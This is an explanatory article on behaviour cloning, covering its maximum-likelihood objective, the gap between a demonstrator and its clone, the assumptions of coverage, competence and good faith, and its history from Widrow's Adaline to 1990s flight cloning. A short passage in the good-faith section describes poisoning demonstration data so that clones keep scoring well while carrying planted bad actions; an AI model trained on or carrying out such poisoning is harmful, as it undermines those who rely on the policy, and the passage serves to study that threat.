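# Behaviour cloning: imitation by maximum likelihood and its assumption that the demonstrator is good

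## The behaviour cloning objective and what it takes for granted

Behaviour cloning is a machine learning method in which a program learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. A person or a machine performs a task, and each situation is stored with the action that followed. A learning algorithm fits a rule that predicts the actions from the situations, and the program then uses that rule to do the task by itself. Engineers have trained cars, robot arms and game-playing programs this way, and language models learn in much the same way when they predict the next word of a text that somebody else wrote. Behaviour cloning belongs to a family of methods called imitation learning, which all start from demonstrations. Some of these methods also try actions out or go back to the demonstrator for corrections, but behaviour cloning does neither. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and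 Misra, 2024) describes it as the dominant approach for learning from a fixed set of recordings.

The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour cloning in four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the rule that will predict actions, choose a loss function that measures how far its predictions are from the recorded actions, and adjust the rule until the loss is small. None of these steps involves checking whether the recorded actions were any good. Whether that matters depends on what one wants from the result.

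### A minute of driving

In driving, for example, the *state* at a given moment is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane and the cyclist ahead. An *action* is what the driver does with the controls at that moment. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each possible action. The *demonstrator*, whom the literature usually calls the expert, is the driver whose policy produced the recorded actions. A *demonstration* is one recorded sequence of states and actions, and the *clone* is the policy fitted to the demonstrations.

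Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, for example, trained a small neural network to copy the autopilot built into CARLA, a driving simulator. Each action consists of three numbers: throttle and brake, each between 0 and 1, and steering, between −1 and 1. The network receives the last quarter of a second of camera images, laser scans, speed readings and points along the lane ahead. These inputs are strictly an observation rather than a state, since they leave out part of the true state, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van, but the mathematics below is the same for both. The network chooses an action twenty times a second, so a one-minute drive takes 1,200 decisions. The number of decisions in a drive is its *horizon*, written H.

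*Reward* is a score for each decision, for example a point for every metre driven safely and a large deduction for a collision. The quality of a policy π, written J(π), is the average total reward it collects over an episode. Recordings for behaviour cloning contain no rewards, but whoever judges the clone afterwards has some reward in mind, even if nobody has written it down.

### From a whole trajectory to a sum of logarithms

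The statistical principle of maximum likelihood is to choose, from a set of candidate explanations, the one under which the observed data were most probable. In behaviour cloning, the data are whole trajectories and the candidates are policies, each with its own network weights θ. Applying the principle therefore requires the probability of a trajectory under a policy.

Suppose that the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. Then a trajectory s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H comes about in steps. The world picks a starting state, the policy picks an action, the world picks the next state, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives

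P(trajectory) = ρ(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · P(s_H | s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁) · π(a_H | s_H)

where ρ is the probability of each starting state and P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) is the probability that action a₁ in state s₁ leads to state s₂. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, sort into two groups:

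log P(trajectory) = [ log ρ(s₁) + the sum of log P(next state | state, action) ] + the sum of log π(action | state)

The parameters θ appear only in the last group. Where the car started and how its tyres gripped the road are facts about the world, and they stay as they are when someone changes the weights of the network. The square bracket is therefore a constant, its derivative with respect to θ is zero, and the policy that makes the trajectories most probable is the one with the largest value of

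log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(a_H | s_H)

added up over all the demonstrations. Put a minus sign in front and the same quantity becomes a loss to minimise, the *log loss*. That is the whole objective.

Dropping the constant removes the transition probabilities, so nobody needs to know the car's physics or have a simulator of it. The formula never included a reward. The remaining sum has a separate term for each decision. The term for decision 900 depends on the state the demonstrator had reached by then, regardless of what the clone would have done at decision 899. Xu and colleagues point to this missing link between time steps as one reason why errors can build up when the clone drives alone.

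### Cross-entropy, squared error and the limit of unlimited data

The form of the log loss depends on the kind of action. If the actions form a list (turn left, go straight, turn right), the policy outputs a probability for each one, and the loss for a decision is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the driver chose. If that probability is 0.8, the loss is 0.22; if it is 0.1, the loss is 2.30. This is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and also the loss for language models, where the list is the vocabulary.

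Steering angles do not come in a list. A common choice is to let the network output a single number μ(s) and to treat the demonstrated angle as that number plus bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with a fixed variance σ². The log loss for one decision is then

−log π(a | s) = (a − μ(s))² / 2σ² + constant

Since σ is fixed, minimising this means minimising the squared difference between the predicted and demonstrated angles. Least squares is therefore maximum likelihood, assuming that demonstrated actions are normally distributed around the predicted ones with fixed variance. Bernard Widrow's least-mean-squares rule already applied least squares to trainable controllers in the 1960s. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) treats the log loss as a classification loss for discrete actions and a regression loss for continuous ones.

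The guess about scatter is easy to make without noticing. Kieto's loss is the squared error for steering plus a Huber loss for each pedal, which equals half the squared error as long as the prediction stays within the pedal's range. If we read this loss as a negative log-likelihood, the factor of two implies that the variance around the network's prediction is half as large for the demonstrator's steering as for each pedal. Probably nobody chose the weights for that reason.

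Now let the number of demonstrations grow without limit. The average log loss approaches its expected value, and Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, write down what minimising that value amounts to. It is the same as minimising

the average, over states the demonstrator visits, of KL( π_demonstrator(· | s) ‖ π_clone(· | s) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single state, it is the sum, over all actions, of the demonstrator's probability for the action times the logarithm of the ratio between the demonstrator's probability and the clone's. The log loss differs from the KL divergence only by the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, a measure of their unpredictability that does not depend on θ. Using the divergence between the two distributions over entire trajectories gives the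 same objective because, as *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) sets out, the trajectory divergence is the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, with states drawn from the demonstrator's runs.

A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the ideal outcome of behaviour cloning, with endless data and a perfect optimiser, is the demonstrator's own policy, including its flaws. The divergence is also asymmetric. If the clone gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator sometimes takes, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the divergence. Giving some probability to actions the demonstrator never takes adds only a finite amount. A clone with a finite loss must therefore give some probability to every action the demonstrator took.

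### Seven good actions and three errors

Suppose the recordings contain the same state ten times: a car coming up to a junction where it must give way. Seven times the driver brakes, which is right. Three times the driver carries on. If the clone brakes with probability p, the log-likelihood of these ten decisions is

7 log p + 3 log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 7/p = 3/(1 − p), so p = 0.7, which matches the observed frequency. Xu and colleagues give a general formula of the same form for any finite set of states and actions. In a state that appears in the demonstrations, the clone's probability for an action is the share of visits on which the demonstrator took it.

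The objective penalises a policy for driving better than the demonstrator. A policy that brakes nine times out of ten is safer at this junction, but its log loss on the ten recorded decisions is 7.65, compared with 6.11 for the policy that brakes seven times out of ten. A policy that always brakes has an infinite loss.

How often the clone fails to brake depends on how it chooses actions after training. If the car samples its action from the fitted probabilities, it drives through the junction without braking 30% of the time. On a route with ten such junctions, it would brake at all of them about 3% of the time, as would the driver it copied. If the car instead always takes the most likely action, it brakes every time.

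Taking the likeliest action can therefore make a clone better than its demonstrator, but only in states where the demonstrator's errors are in the minority. If a driver brakes correctly in three of ten recordings of the same state and fails to brake in the other seven, the clone never brakes in that state. The rule is a majority vote among the recorded decisions in each state, so the clone repeats an error whenever most of those decisions share it. A real dataset also seldom contains exactly the same state ten times. The network has to pool decisions from states it represents as similar, and the vote is reliable only to the extent that those states call for the same action.

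*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generalises the example. In its setting, a clean expert takes good actions, and a corruption replaces them with something else at a rate η. The learner sees only the mixture, (1 − η) parts clean expert to η parts corruption. The junction above is the case where η = 0.3 and the corruption never brakes. Maximum likelihood on such data converges to the mixture. The log loss cannot separate the clean part from the rest, because the clean expert alone fits the recordings worse than the mixture does. Even if the learner knows the rate and form of the corruption and builds both into the likelihood, the direct guarantee covers only how closely the corrupted version of its policy matches the corrupted version of the expert's.

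If full braking is coded as 1 and no braking as 0, the prediction that minimises squared error over the ten decisions is their mean, 0.7. A clone trained this way presses the brake seven-tenths of the way down every time, which never happens in the ten demonstrations.

### An obstacle in the middle of the road

Averaging does more damage when every demonstration is good. Let an obstacle stand in the middle of the road, with half the drivers passing it on the left (steering −1) and half on the right (steering +1). A policy that outputs a single steering value a has an average squared error of

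½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

which is smallest at a = 0. The clone drives straight into the obstacle. All the drivers were competent, the data were plentiful and the optimiser did its job. The fault lies in the bell curve hidden inside the squared error, which has one peak where the drivers' choices have two. A policy that picks from the list left, straight, right and trains with cross-entropy would learn half, zero and half, and would get past the obstacle whichever side it drew.

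*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reports the same effect in a robot task, where an arm had to push a block to a target with an obstacle in the way. The training set held 100 demonstrations, half going left around the obstacle and half going right. Behaviour cloning with squared error learned to push the block forward into the obstacle, while a controller that moved towards one of several candidate next states went round it.

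Results from real driving are less clear-cut. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) tested several kinds of clone on a real car, on three stretches where a side road branches off and a model might steer between the two routes. The regression model's swerve rate towards the side road was 89%. Of the five models that can represent more than one peak, four scored between 33% and 44%, and the fifth scored 66%. Each rate is based on only nine passes, with slight swerves counted as half, so the differences among those five mean little. The regression model also minimised absolute rather than squared error, so its best prediction is the median of the demonstrated angles, not their mean. The models that swerved less did not need fewer safety-driver interventions overall. The study's explanation is that ordinary road-following rarely offers two good choices.

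Researchers disagree about how much the obstacle example explains about robot learning more broadly. The usual argument for generative policies, which draw actions from a learned distribution instead of predicting a single one, has been that they can represent several good options. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Physical AI*, cite an insertion task with a tolerance of one millimetre on which a policy of this kind succeeded 83.3% of the time and squared-error regression 6.7%. But Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared the two approaches on 28 benchmarks using the same network architecture for both, and the advantage disappeared on most of them. It remained mainly on tasks that demand high precision. The insertion task also demands high precision, so the generative policy's advantage there may owe less to representing several good options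 than it seems.

They also replaced the generative policy's random draw with the average of 64 draws, which should make the policy fail badly if it had learned to go either left or right. Success fell only slightly, from 97% to 95% on one task and from 80% to 76% on the hardest. Finally, they retrained both kinds of policy on data from a demonstrator that always does the same thing in the same state. The generative policy still had the higher success rate, 72% to 64%. On the original human data the rates were 78% and 58%, so removing the variation cut the lead by more than half, and the variety of human demonstrations may well account for part of it.

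Averaging seems to be a real failure, but only when there are two or more good actions, a bad one between them, and nothing in the observation to show which good action is wanted. Designers can often remove the last condition by making the intended choice visible in the observation. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that its driving tests don't examine choices between routes, because the observation shows the intended route. In its separate test with several valid regions to aim for, squared-error cloning had a mean distance of 4.02, compared with 0.61 to 0.68 for the generative methods (smaller is better).

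### Two gaps

Suppose the clone is disappointing. It collects less reward than the best policy anyone could write for the task. There are two places where the missing reward can have gone, and adding and subtracting the demonstrator's own score separates them:

J(best) − J(clone) = [ J(best) − J(demonstrator) ] + [ J(demonstrator) − J(clone) ]

The first bracket is the *demonstrator gap*, the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the best achievable reward. The second is what Xu and colleagues call the *imitation gap*, the demonstrator's expected reward minus the clone's.

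Suppose braking at the junction earns a reward of 1 and carrying on earns 0. The best policy scores 1 and the driver scores 0.7, so the demonstrator gap is 0.3. A clone that samples its actions from the distribution it has learned also scores 0.7. Its imitation gap is zero because it imitates the driver perfectly, including failing to brake three times in ten. A clone that always takes the likeliest action scores 1, so its imitation gap is −0.3, which exactly cancels the demonstrator gap. An imitation gap can therefore be negative, but this requires a decision rule that the likelihood doesn't supply and a demonstrator who chooses the better action most of the time.

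The likelihood controls only the imitation gap. The parameters θ appear in J(clone) and nowhere else in the identity, and fitting them pulls the clone towards the demonstrator. Collecting more data has no effect on the demonstrator gap either. Ten thousand visits to the junction with the same habits give a more exact estimate of 0.7. (How tightly a small log loss limits the imitation gap, and how the limit depends on the horizon, is a question that theorists worked on from 2010 to 2025.)

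The two gaps can be hard to tell apart in papers on imitation learning, partly because of notation. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, π* (read "pi star") usually means the optimal policy. Many imitation papers use the same symbol for the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues do this, but warn that their π* "is an arbitrary policy, and is not assumed to be optimal". They bound how far the clone falls short of that policy. Their theorems therefore hold for a bad driver as well as a good one, and a faithful copy of a bad driver will also drive badly.

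### What users add

Maximum likelihood does not require an optimal demonstrator. One can compute the log loss for any recordings, and minimising it always selects the available policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. People who deploy a clone want more than that, and to get it they rely on four assumptions that the objective does not contain.

*Realisability* is the assumption that the set of policies under consideration includes the demonstrator's. Foster and colleagues state it formally as the condition under which their main guarantees hold. It can fail however large the policy's neural network is. In the obstacle example, for instance, no setting of the weights gives a single bell curve two peaks. It can also fail because the demonstrator has information that the policy lacks. If a human driver responds to a siren, no function of the camera images alone will reproduce the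 response. Kieto's setup contains a small case of this. At a junction, the list of lane points given to the network follows whichever branch comes first in the simulator's map, while the autopilot may take another. As in the obstacle example, two recordings can then have much the same inputs but show the car turning different ways.

Users of behaviour cloning assume that *coverage*, the degree to which the demonstrations contain the states the clone will meet, is high enough. The log loss is averaged over the demonstrator's states and does not constrain the clone's behaviour outside them. In the counting formula of Xu and colleagues, a clone in a state that no demonstration contains assigns equal probability to every action. They give an example with two decisions and two equally likely starting states, in which both demonstrations happen to begin in the same state. The clone copies the expert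 there, but half of its own runs begin in the other state, where it picks one of two actions at random. It therefore goes wrong at the first step in a quarter of its runs, which leads to a dead end and forfeits both rewards. The imitation gap is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 out of a possible 2, even though the expert never errs and the clone fits its data perfectly.

The clone's own errors can also lead it into unfamiliar states. Belkhale and colleagues describe how a small error in one action slightly shifts the next state, which changes the next action, and how these shifts can carry the policy outside the region the data cover. Low error on recorded states is therefore weak evidence that a policy can drive. Kieto's network predicts the autopilot's steering to within 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, but he says explicitly that this figure alone does not show that the network can drive. To show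 that, he ran the network unassisted for hours in the simulator, with no other vehicles on the road, and reports that it had no collisions.

The distribution of the data matters more here than the amount. The network trained on 448 recordings, about 3.3 hours of driving, which Kieto had balanced between left turns, right turns and going straight. But a 30-second recording consists mostly of the approach and the exit, so 89% of the training examples were still of straight driving and under 5% were of right turns. A filter meant to remove ambiguous examples also removed some of the moments when a turn begins. The prediction error on right turns stayed at about twice the error on straight road throughout.

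*Competence* is the assumption that the demonstrator gap is small, so that copying well means performing well. Most people have this assumption in mind when they call the demonstrator an expert. Gammelli and colleagues explain that imitation learning can do without a reward function because it assumes that the expert provides "optimal, or at least good, behavior". Xu and colleagues similarly say that the aim is a high-quality policy, so one often assumes a nearly optimal expert. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) go further and set the goal as matching the optimal policy itself. They observe that most imitation algorithms then have to assume that this policy generated all the demonstrations. Their counterexample is driving data from electric vehicles, whose owners vary widely in skill.

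These statements are consistent with the remark that the expert may be arbitrary, because they describe the same calculation with different goals. The demonstrator's competence is essential if the goal is a safe car, but irrelevant if the goal is to reproduce a driver, as in a traffic simulation that needs realistic bad drivers.

A demonstrator's competence also depends on the reward used to judge it, and the recordings do not contain a reward. Kieto's autopilot drove at a fixed target speed of 18 miles per hour and never changed lanes. It may be close to the best achievable at avoiding collisions, but it is poor at getting the passenger there quickly, and a perfect clone would be equally slow. The demonstrator gap can therefore be small or large for the same recordings, depending on what the user cares about.

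A dataset can be good in the technical sense even when the demonstrator behaves badly. Belkhale and colleagues define a dataset's quality by how closely the states the clone visits match those the demonstrator visits. This definition is useful for reducing the imitation gap. But by this measure, a driver who ran every red light with perfect consistency could supply very high-quality data, probably better than the data from a good driver who hesitates.

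*Good faith* is the assumption that nobody chose the demonstrations to harm or mislead the learner. It usually goes unstated, but Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021) observe in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* that most existing approaches take all demonstrations to be "reliable and trustworthy". When many strangers contribute recordings to a shared pool, assuming good faith means trusting those strangers, and Bühler and Schutera (2026) find in *!Imperio, smolVLA* that the open-source robotics community relies on this kind of trust.

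Good faith is easy to confuse with competence, since a violation of either puts bad actions into the data. A learner driver who stalls at junctions is incompetent but honest. The stalls happen where the learner lacks skill, and other drivers' recordings may outweigh them. Someone acting in bad faith can plan the bad actions with the learning algorithm in mind, place them where they will do the most damage, and drive excellently everywhere else. Neither a small demonstrator gap on ordinary roads nor a clone that performs well is therefore evidence of good faith. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) found that clones trained on tampered demonstrations can score almost as well on their normal task as clones trained on clean ones.

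## Trainable controllers and their teachers, 1960 to 1988

In the early 1960s, Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, and his students built some of the earliest machines that learned control by example. They needed to take little on trust about the demonstrator in their best-known experiment, because it was another controller, and an engineer can work out in advance how well a controller will perform. Human teachers introduced the problem of flawed demonstrations, and by 1988 researchers were trying to correct those flaws.

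### The Adaline and its reference switch

In Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, the machine is a box about the size of a lunch pail with sixteen toggle switches in a four-by-four grid. They named it Adaline, for "adaptive linear". An operator sets the switches to form a crude pattern, such as a letter T. Each switch supplies an input x of +1 or −1, and a seventeenth input is always +1. The circuit multiplies each input by a weight, which the operator sets with a knob, and adds up the results:

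s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

The output is +1 if s is above zero and −1 otherwise, so w₀ sets the threshold that the sum of the other sixteen terms must exceed.

A separate reference switch sets the output the operator wants for the pattern. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, call this the *desired response*. When an Adaline learns to control something, the desired response is the demonstrated action. If the operator flips the switch the wrong way, the same arithmetic trains the machine towards the wrong answer.

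To train the machine, the operator reads the error, which is the desired response d minus the sum s, and turns all seventeen knobs by the same amount until the error is zero. Suppose d = +1 and s = −0.7. The error is 1.7, so each weight has to remove 1.7/17 = 0.1 of it. Weights whose input is +1 go up by 0.1 and weights whose input is −1 go down by 0.1. Either way the sum gains 0.1, and after seventeen changes it has risen from −0.7 to 1.0. The operator then moves on to the next pattern, which disturbs the weights again, so on returning to the first pattern the operator finds an error that is small but not necessarily zero. In symbols, each change is

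new wᵢ = wᵢ + μ (d − s) xᵢ, with μ = 1/17

This is the least-mean-squares rule. The squared error on one pattern is (d − s)², and its derivative with respect to wᵢ is −2(d − s)xᵢ, so the rule moves every weight a short way against the slope of the squared error. The operator wants to reduce the average error over all patterns, but computing the slope of that average would take a pass through every pattern, so the rule uses the slope for a single pattern instead. If the patterns come up at random, the steps go in the right direction on average. Statisticians call this stochastic gradient descent, and variants of it are still used to train neural networks.

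Each update multiplies the error on the current pattern by (1 − 17μ). Some of the error remains if μ is below 1/17, and the error grows if μ is above 2/17. McGahan and Treado (1964) express the same limits as a constant between zero and two in their master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Pattern Recognition and Classification Using Adaptive Linear Neuron Devices*. In their simulations, training took the fewest steps when the constant was near one.

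The rule also has a weakness, because it calculates the error from the sum s rather than from the final output of +1 or −1. If d = +1 and s = 3, the machine already gives the right answer, but the error is −2 and the rule lowers the sum. McGahan and Treado construct a case in which a straight line separates the two classes of pattern but the rule still fails to converge. Using squared error implies that the targets are spread around the prediction in a bell curve, an assumption that suits a steering angle better than a choice between left and right.

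### Balancing a broom

According to the abstract of Widrow's *Pattern Recognition and Adaptive Control*, keeping a machine steady becomes the same problem as recognising a letter T once a pattern represents the state of the system. The states in which the teacher would push left form one class and those in which it would push right form the other, so learning to control means learning to tell the classes apart. Widrow and F. W. Smith took up the idea in "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems", a chapter in a 1964 symposium volume.

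The main demonstration was the broom balancer, which McGahan and Treado describe in the same year. An electric motor drives a cart left or right, and a rod stands on the cart like a broom on an open hand. The controller must keep the rod upright without letting the cart run far to either side. It chooses only the motor's direction, so it needs just two outputs, +1 and −1.

Its inputs are the position and velocity of the cart and of the rod. Each measurement falls into one of several levels, and each level has a code made of +1s and −1s. The designers had to choose these codes carefully, because a single Adaline can represent only some ways of dividing patterns into two classes. With two inputs, each +1 or −1, it can represent 14 of the 16 possible divisions. One it cannot represent is "push right when the inputs agree, left when they differ". With four such inputs, it can represent 1,882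 of 65,536, by McGahan and Treado's count.

The way measurements are coded greatly affects which rules the Adaline can copy. For a speech recogniser, the Stanford group coded four levels of loudness as 000, 001, 011 and 111, with 0 standing for −1. If the cart's position is coded this way, each step up in level flips one more element, which has its own weight, so position can contribute any amount to the sum at each level. With the other three measurements coded the same way, the Adaline can copy any rule that adds up a separate score for each measurement and pushes according to the sign of the total. It can't in general copy a rule in which the score for the rod's angle depends on where the cart is. The realisability assumption is that the learner can copy the teacher's rule, and here the designers could check it if they knew that rule.

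The Adaline was trained while the other controller ran the cart. It received the same measurements, with the other controller's output as the desired response, and its weights changed until the two outputs agreed. The Adaline could then take over. This is behaviour cloning, except that the Adaline learned live instead of from stored recordings.

### Who the teacher was

McGahan and Treado identify the teacher only as "another type of controller". A later account, Harvey Mudd College's *Control Applications of Neural Nets*, likewise has the Adaline observing an operating controller. Neither account describes the controller as human or optimal.

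For some systems, though, control theory supplies a teacher that is optimal by proof. Take a cart without a rod, which a motor can accelerate at 1 metre per second per second in either direction, and which has to come to rest at a mark in the shortest possible time. If x is its distance to the right of the mark and v its velocity to the right, the best rule is to push left when

x + ½ v|v|

is positive and right when it is negative. A cart 2 metres to the right and moving left at 1 metre per second scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the motor keeps pushing left. At 2 metres per second the score is zero, which is the moment to start braking, and the cart then stops exactly on the mark. The rule adds a score for position to a score for velocity, so a suitably coded Adaline can approximate it as closely as the levels allow.

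With such a teacher, the demonstrator gap is zero. The teacher's optimality need not be assumed, because it follows from the equations of the cart and the decision to minimise time. It holds only for that goal and for a cart without friction.

Gaines and Quarmby (1968), in *The convergence of adaptive pattern classifiers in control systems*, consider why one would train a machine to copy a rule that could simply be installed. In their set-up, a satisfactory controller runs the system while an adaptive one sees the same inputs and receives a reward or a punishment according to whether its output matches. The learner will end up mimicking the standard controller as far as it can, but it cannot arrive at a new and better policy. Gaines and Quarmby therefore consider the arrangement of practical interest only when the existing controller is a black box that needs replacing, such as a skilled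 human operator. They cite Widrow and Smith for this, who may therefore have had human teachers in mind too.

Copying is safest when the teacher is a known control law, but that is also when it is least needed. It is most useful when the teacher is a person whose rule nobody can write down, and the teacher's competence must then be assumed because it can't be proved.

Gaines and Quarmby also find the word "teacher" misleading. They don't explain why, but their paper uses "trainer" for a device that makes the task easier or harder depending on how the learner is doing. A controller that merely does its job while a machine copies it makes no such adjustments.

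They themselves aimed to do without a standard controller. In one experiment, two identical learners each steered a simulated boat across a river 1,000 feet wide. After each crossing, the faster learner was rewarded for every decision it had made and the slower one was punished for every decision. In one run, one boat came close to the best possible route while the other got worse. In another, both settled on fairly poor routes. Learning from results isn't limited by a demonstrator's skill, but it was unreliable here, partly because the only measure of each decision was the time taken for the whole crossing.

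### Was 1964 the beginning?

Writers on imitation learning often cite Widrow and Smith's 1964 chapter as the origin of behaviour cloning, but that date is somewhat late even for the Stanford work. The chapter came from a symposium held in June 1963, and Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists *Pattern Recognition and Adaptive Control* in conference proceedings from 1962, two years before the journal version.

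P. E. K. Donaldson, of the Physiological Laboratory in Cambridge, has a possible claim to be earlier. His "Error decorrelation: a technique for matching a class of functions" appeared in 1960. Michie and Michie (1998), in *Simulator-mediated acquisition of a dynamic control skill*, a paper on human and machine learning of pole balancing, cite it alongside work on behavioural clones from the 1990s. The title alone doesn't settle what Donaldson's technique was for, but the abstract of his follow-up is more informative. Donaldson (1964) studied a person performing a balancing task and found that a time delay plus a three-term controller described the person's behaviour fairly well. (A three-term controller reacts to the current error, to its accumulated total and to how fast it is changing.)

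Behaviour cloning matches a model to a person's actions and then uses it in the person's place, but the abstract describes only a method for studying operators. Donaldson checked the model by using it to predict the operator's characteristic frequency. He cites earlier work on human operators, including a 1947 paper by Arnold Tustin on how people respond in manual control.

Donaldson is a plausible forerunner in copying people, but the Stanford group has the better-documented claim to the whole sequence of watching a controller, fitting its decisions and taking over from it. The name "behavioural cloning", which dates from the 1990s, and the interpretation of the method as maximum likelihood both came later. Citing 1964 is reasonable if it isn't taken to mean that the field began by imitating human experts.

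### Pictures and people, 1988

In 1988, Tolat and Widrow's *An Adaptive "Broom Balancer" with Visual Inputs* replaced the earlier broom balancer's four measurements with simulated camera images of only 5 by 11 pixels. A single image shows where the cart and the rod are but not how they are moving, so the Adaline received two images taken a tenth of a second apart. It therefore had 110 weights, one for each pixel, plus the threshold.

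According to Harvey Mudd College's account, the Adaline was trained on 4,225 image pairs, each with a "teacher's input" specifying the force to apply to the cart. The Adaline learned only the direction of the force, and after 1,000 training cycles the error was 3.4%. It is not clear from this account whether a person or a formula supplied the forces.

The fit is better than it may sound. Widrow and Lehr report that an Adaline can learn, on average, about twice as many random patterns with random answers as it has weights, or about 222 patterns here. It came close to fitting 4,225 pairs only because the teacher's decisions varied with the images in a regular, nearly linear way.

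According to the abstract, the Adaline kept the simulated rod from falling, although the training set covered only a fraction of the possible states. If the 3.4% refers to the training pairs, the Adaline's output differed from its teacher's on about 144 of them. Evidently not every difference matters, because a wrong push does little harm when the rod is almost upright and almost still, and the next push can undo it.

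In the same month, Allon Guez and John Selinsky of Drexel University published *A neuromorphic controller with a human teacher* (1988), in which they trained a neural network to balance a rod on a cart. They found that the network did significantly better when they first filtered the human's data using a dynamic model of the teacher, which describes how the person's responses unfold over time. Their journal article, *A trainable neuromorphic controller* (1988), compares four kinds of training: linear, nonlinear, "human" and "filtered human". The abstracts do not give the size of the improvement.

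They also do not specify what the filter removed, but Donaldson's time delay suggests one candidate. Suppose a person takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the rod swings through the upright from left to right. For the next 0.2 seconds, the person still pushes as if the rod were leaning left. A recording that matches each state with the action at the same instant therefore pairs a right-leaning rod with a push meant for a left-leaning one. Least squares will fit this wrong pairing even if the person is balancing the rod competently.

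*A trainable controller based on neural network* (1988), another paper on this type of controller, says in its abstract that the trainer can be a human or "any system that has achieved the desired control performance". This makes the competence assumption an explicit condition of use. According to the abstract, the method works even when nobody knows an explicit control law, the case that Gaines and Quarmby had thought worth the effort.

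Yet the need for a filter implies that a competent teacher isn't enough. Guez and Selinsky had to add knowledge about the human that the state-action pairs did not contain, and the filter is only as good as that knowledge. If their model mistook a deliberately late push for a slow reaction, filtering would remove some of the skill they wanted to copy.

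## Copying human pilots and drivers in the 1990s

In 1990 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, published *Cognitive Models from Subcognitive Skills*, a chapter on pole balancing written with Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie. A subcognitive skill is one that people exercise without conscious thought, so they can show it but cannot fully describe it. A program can instead learn the skill from recordings of people performing it. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Ivan Bratko, a computer scientist in Ljubljana, credits Michie with coining the phrase "behavioural cloning" for this approach in 1993.

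### Skills that people cannot write down

Bratko also describes an experiment in which eight students practised controlling a simulated cart and pole without knowing what it was. They saw only four bars on a screen, which showed the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Two students who had completed the task at least once then spent about a week trying to write their skill down as a computer program. They wrote numerous versions, typically about 30 lines long, but none of the programs could complete the task. Yet control theory offers a one-line solution, which multiplies each of the four measurements by a suitable number, adds the results, and pushes in the direction given by the sign of the total.

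One of the two, Andrej Zalar, later gave a learning program two ten-second recordings of his own control and obtained several controllers that worked. This was not quite a fair comparison between writing and recording, because by then Zalar knew that he was balancing a pole, could watch an animation of it, and had taken special care to demonstrate cleanly.

The successful clone that Bratko examined reversed its push on the cart about five times as often as Zalar did, and the resulting motion looked more like the textbook controller's than Zalar's. This mattered to Michie and Bratko because they wanted readable rules that would explain the human skill, as well as a machine that could do the job. Bratko suspects that the usual representation is at fault. It treats a recording as an unordered set of states and actions, whereas an operator's choice depends on what has just happened and on a goal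 that exists only in the operator's head.

### Thirty flights each

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, moved from the pole to an aircraft in a flight simulator. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, retell the study in detail. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times. The plan had seven stages:

1. take off and climb to 2,000 feet
2. level out and fly to a point 32,000 feet from the start
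3. turn right to a heading of about 330 degrees
4. turn left, back towards the runway
5. line up with the runway
6. descend
7. land

The simulator wrote a record whenever the pilot changed a control. A flight produced up to 1,000 records, and the whole study produced about 90,000. Each record contained the control settings and fifteen facts about the aircraft, such as its altitude, airspeed and the angle of its wings.

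A pilot takes at least a second to respond to something sudden, so the researchers paired each action with the state a set time earlier. Like Guez and Selinsky's filter, this delay roughly models the human teacher. Reaction times vary, and a pilot often prepares a response before the event. Bain and Sammut accept that nobody can know which stimulus prompted an action.

A standard program called C4.5 then turned the records into rules in the form of decision trees. Each tree is a set of nested questions about the measurements, with a control setting at the end of each branch. The program built four trees for each stage of the flight, one each for the elevator (which pitches the nose up or down), the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps. The flight had seven stages, so each pilot's clone consisted of 28 trees.

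Some of the trees are very short. One pilot's elevator tree for take-off holds the elevator level while the aircraft is standing still, pulls the nose up firmly once it is moving, and returns to level when the elevation passes 4. The autopilot carried out each decision with the same delay that the researchers had assumed for the pilot, so the nose kept rising for a while and usually reached an elevation of 11, close to the pilot's own figure.

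The four trees for a stage had no explicit link, but they could still work together because one tree could change a measurement that another responded to. In a simplified version of the left turn, the roller tree banks the aircraft, and the elevator tree pulls back on the stick once the bank angle exceeds 2, and harder once it exceeds 10.

The researchers cloned each pilot separately because people fly the same plan in different ways. To hold a steady altitude, one pilot may adjust the throttle (more speed gives more lift), while another regularly adjusts the elevator to raise or lower the nose. Both methods work, but trees trained on both pilots' records could mix them in a way that fails. When the aircraft sinks a little, the first pilot leaves the elevator alone and the second leaves the throttle alone. If the trees copied the first pilot's elevator and the second pilot's throttle, they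 would move neither control and the aircraft would keep sinking.

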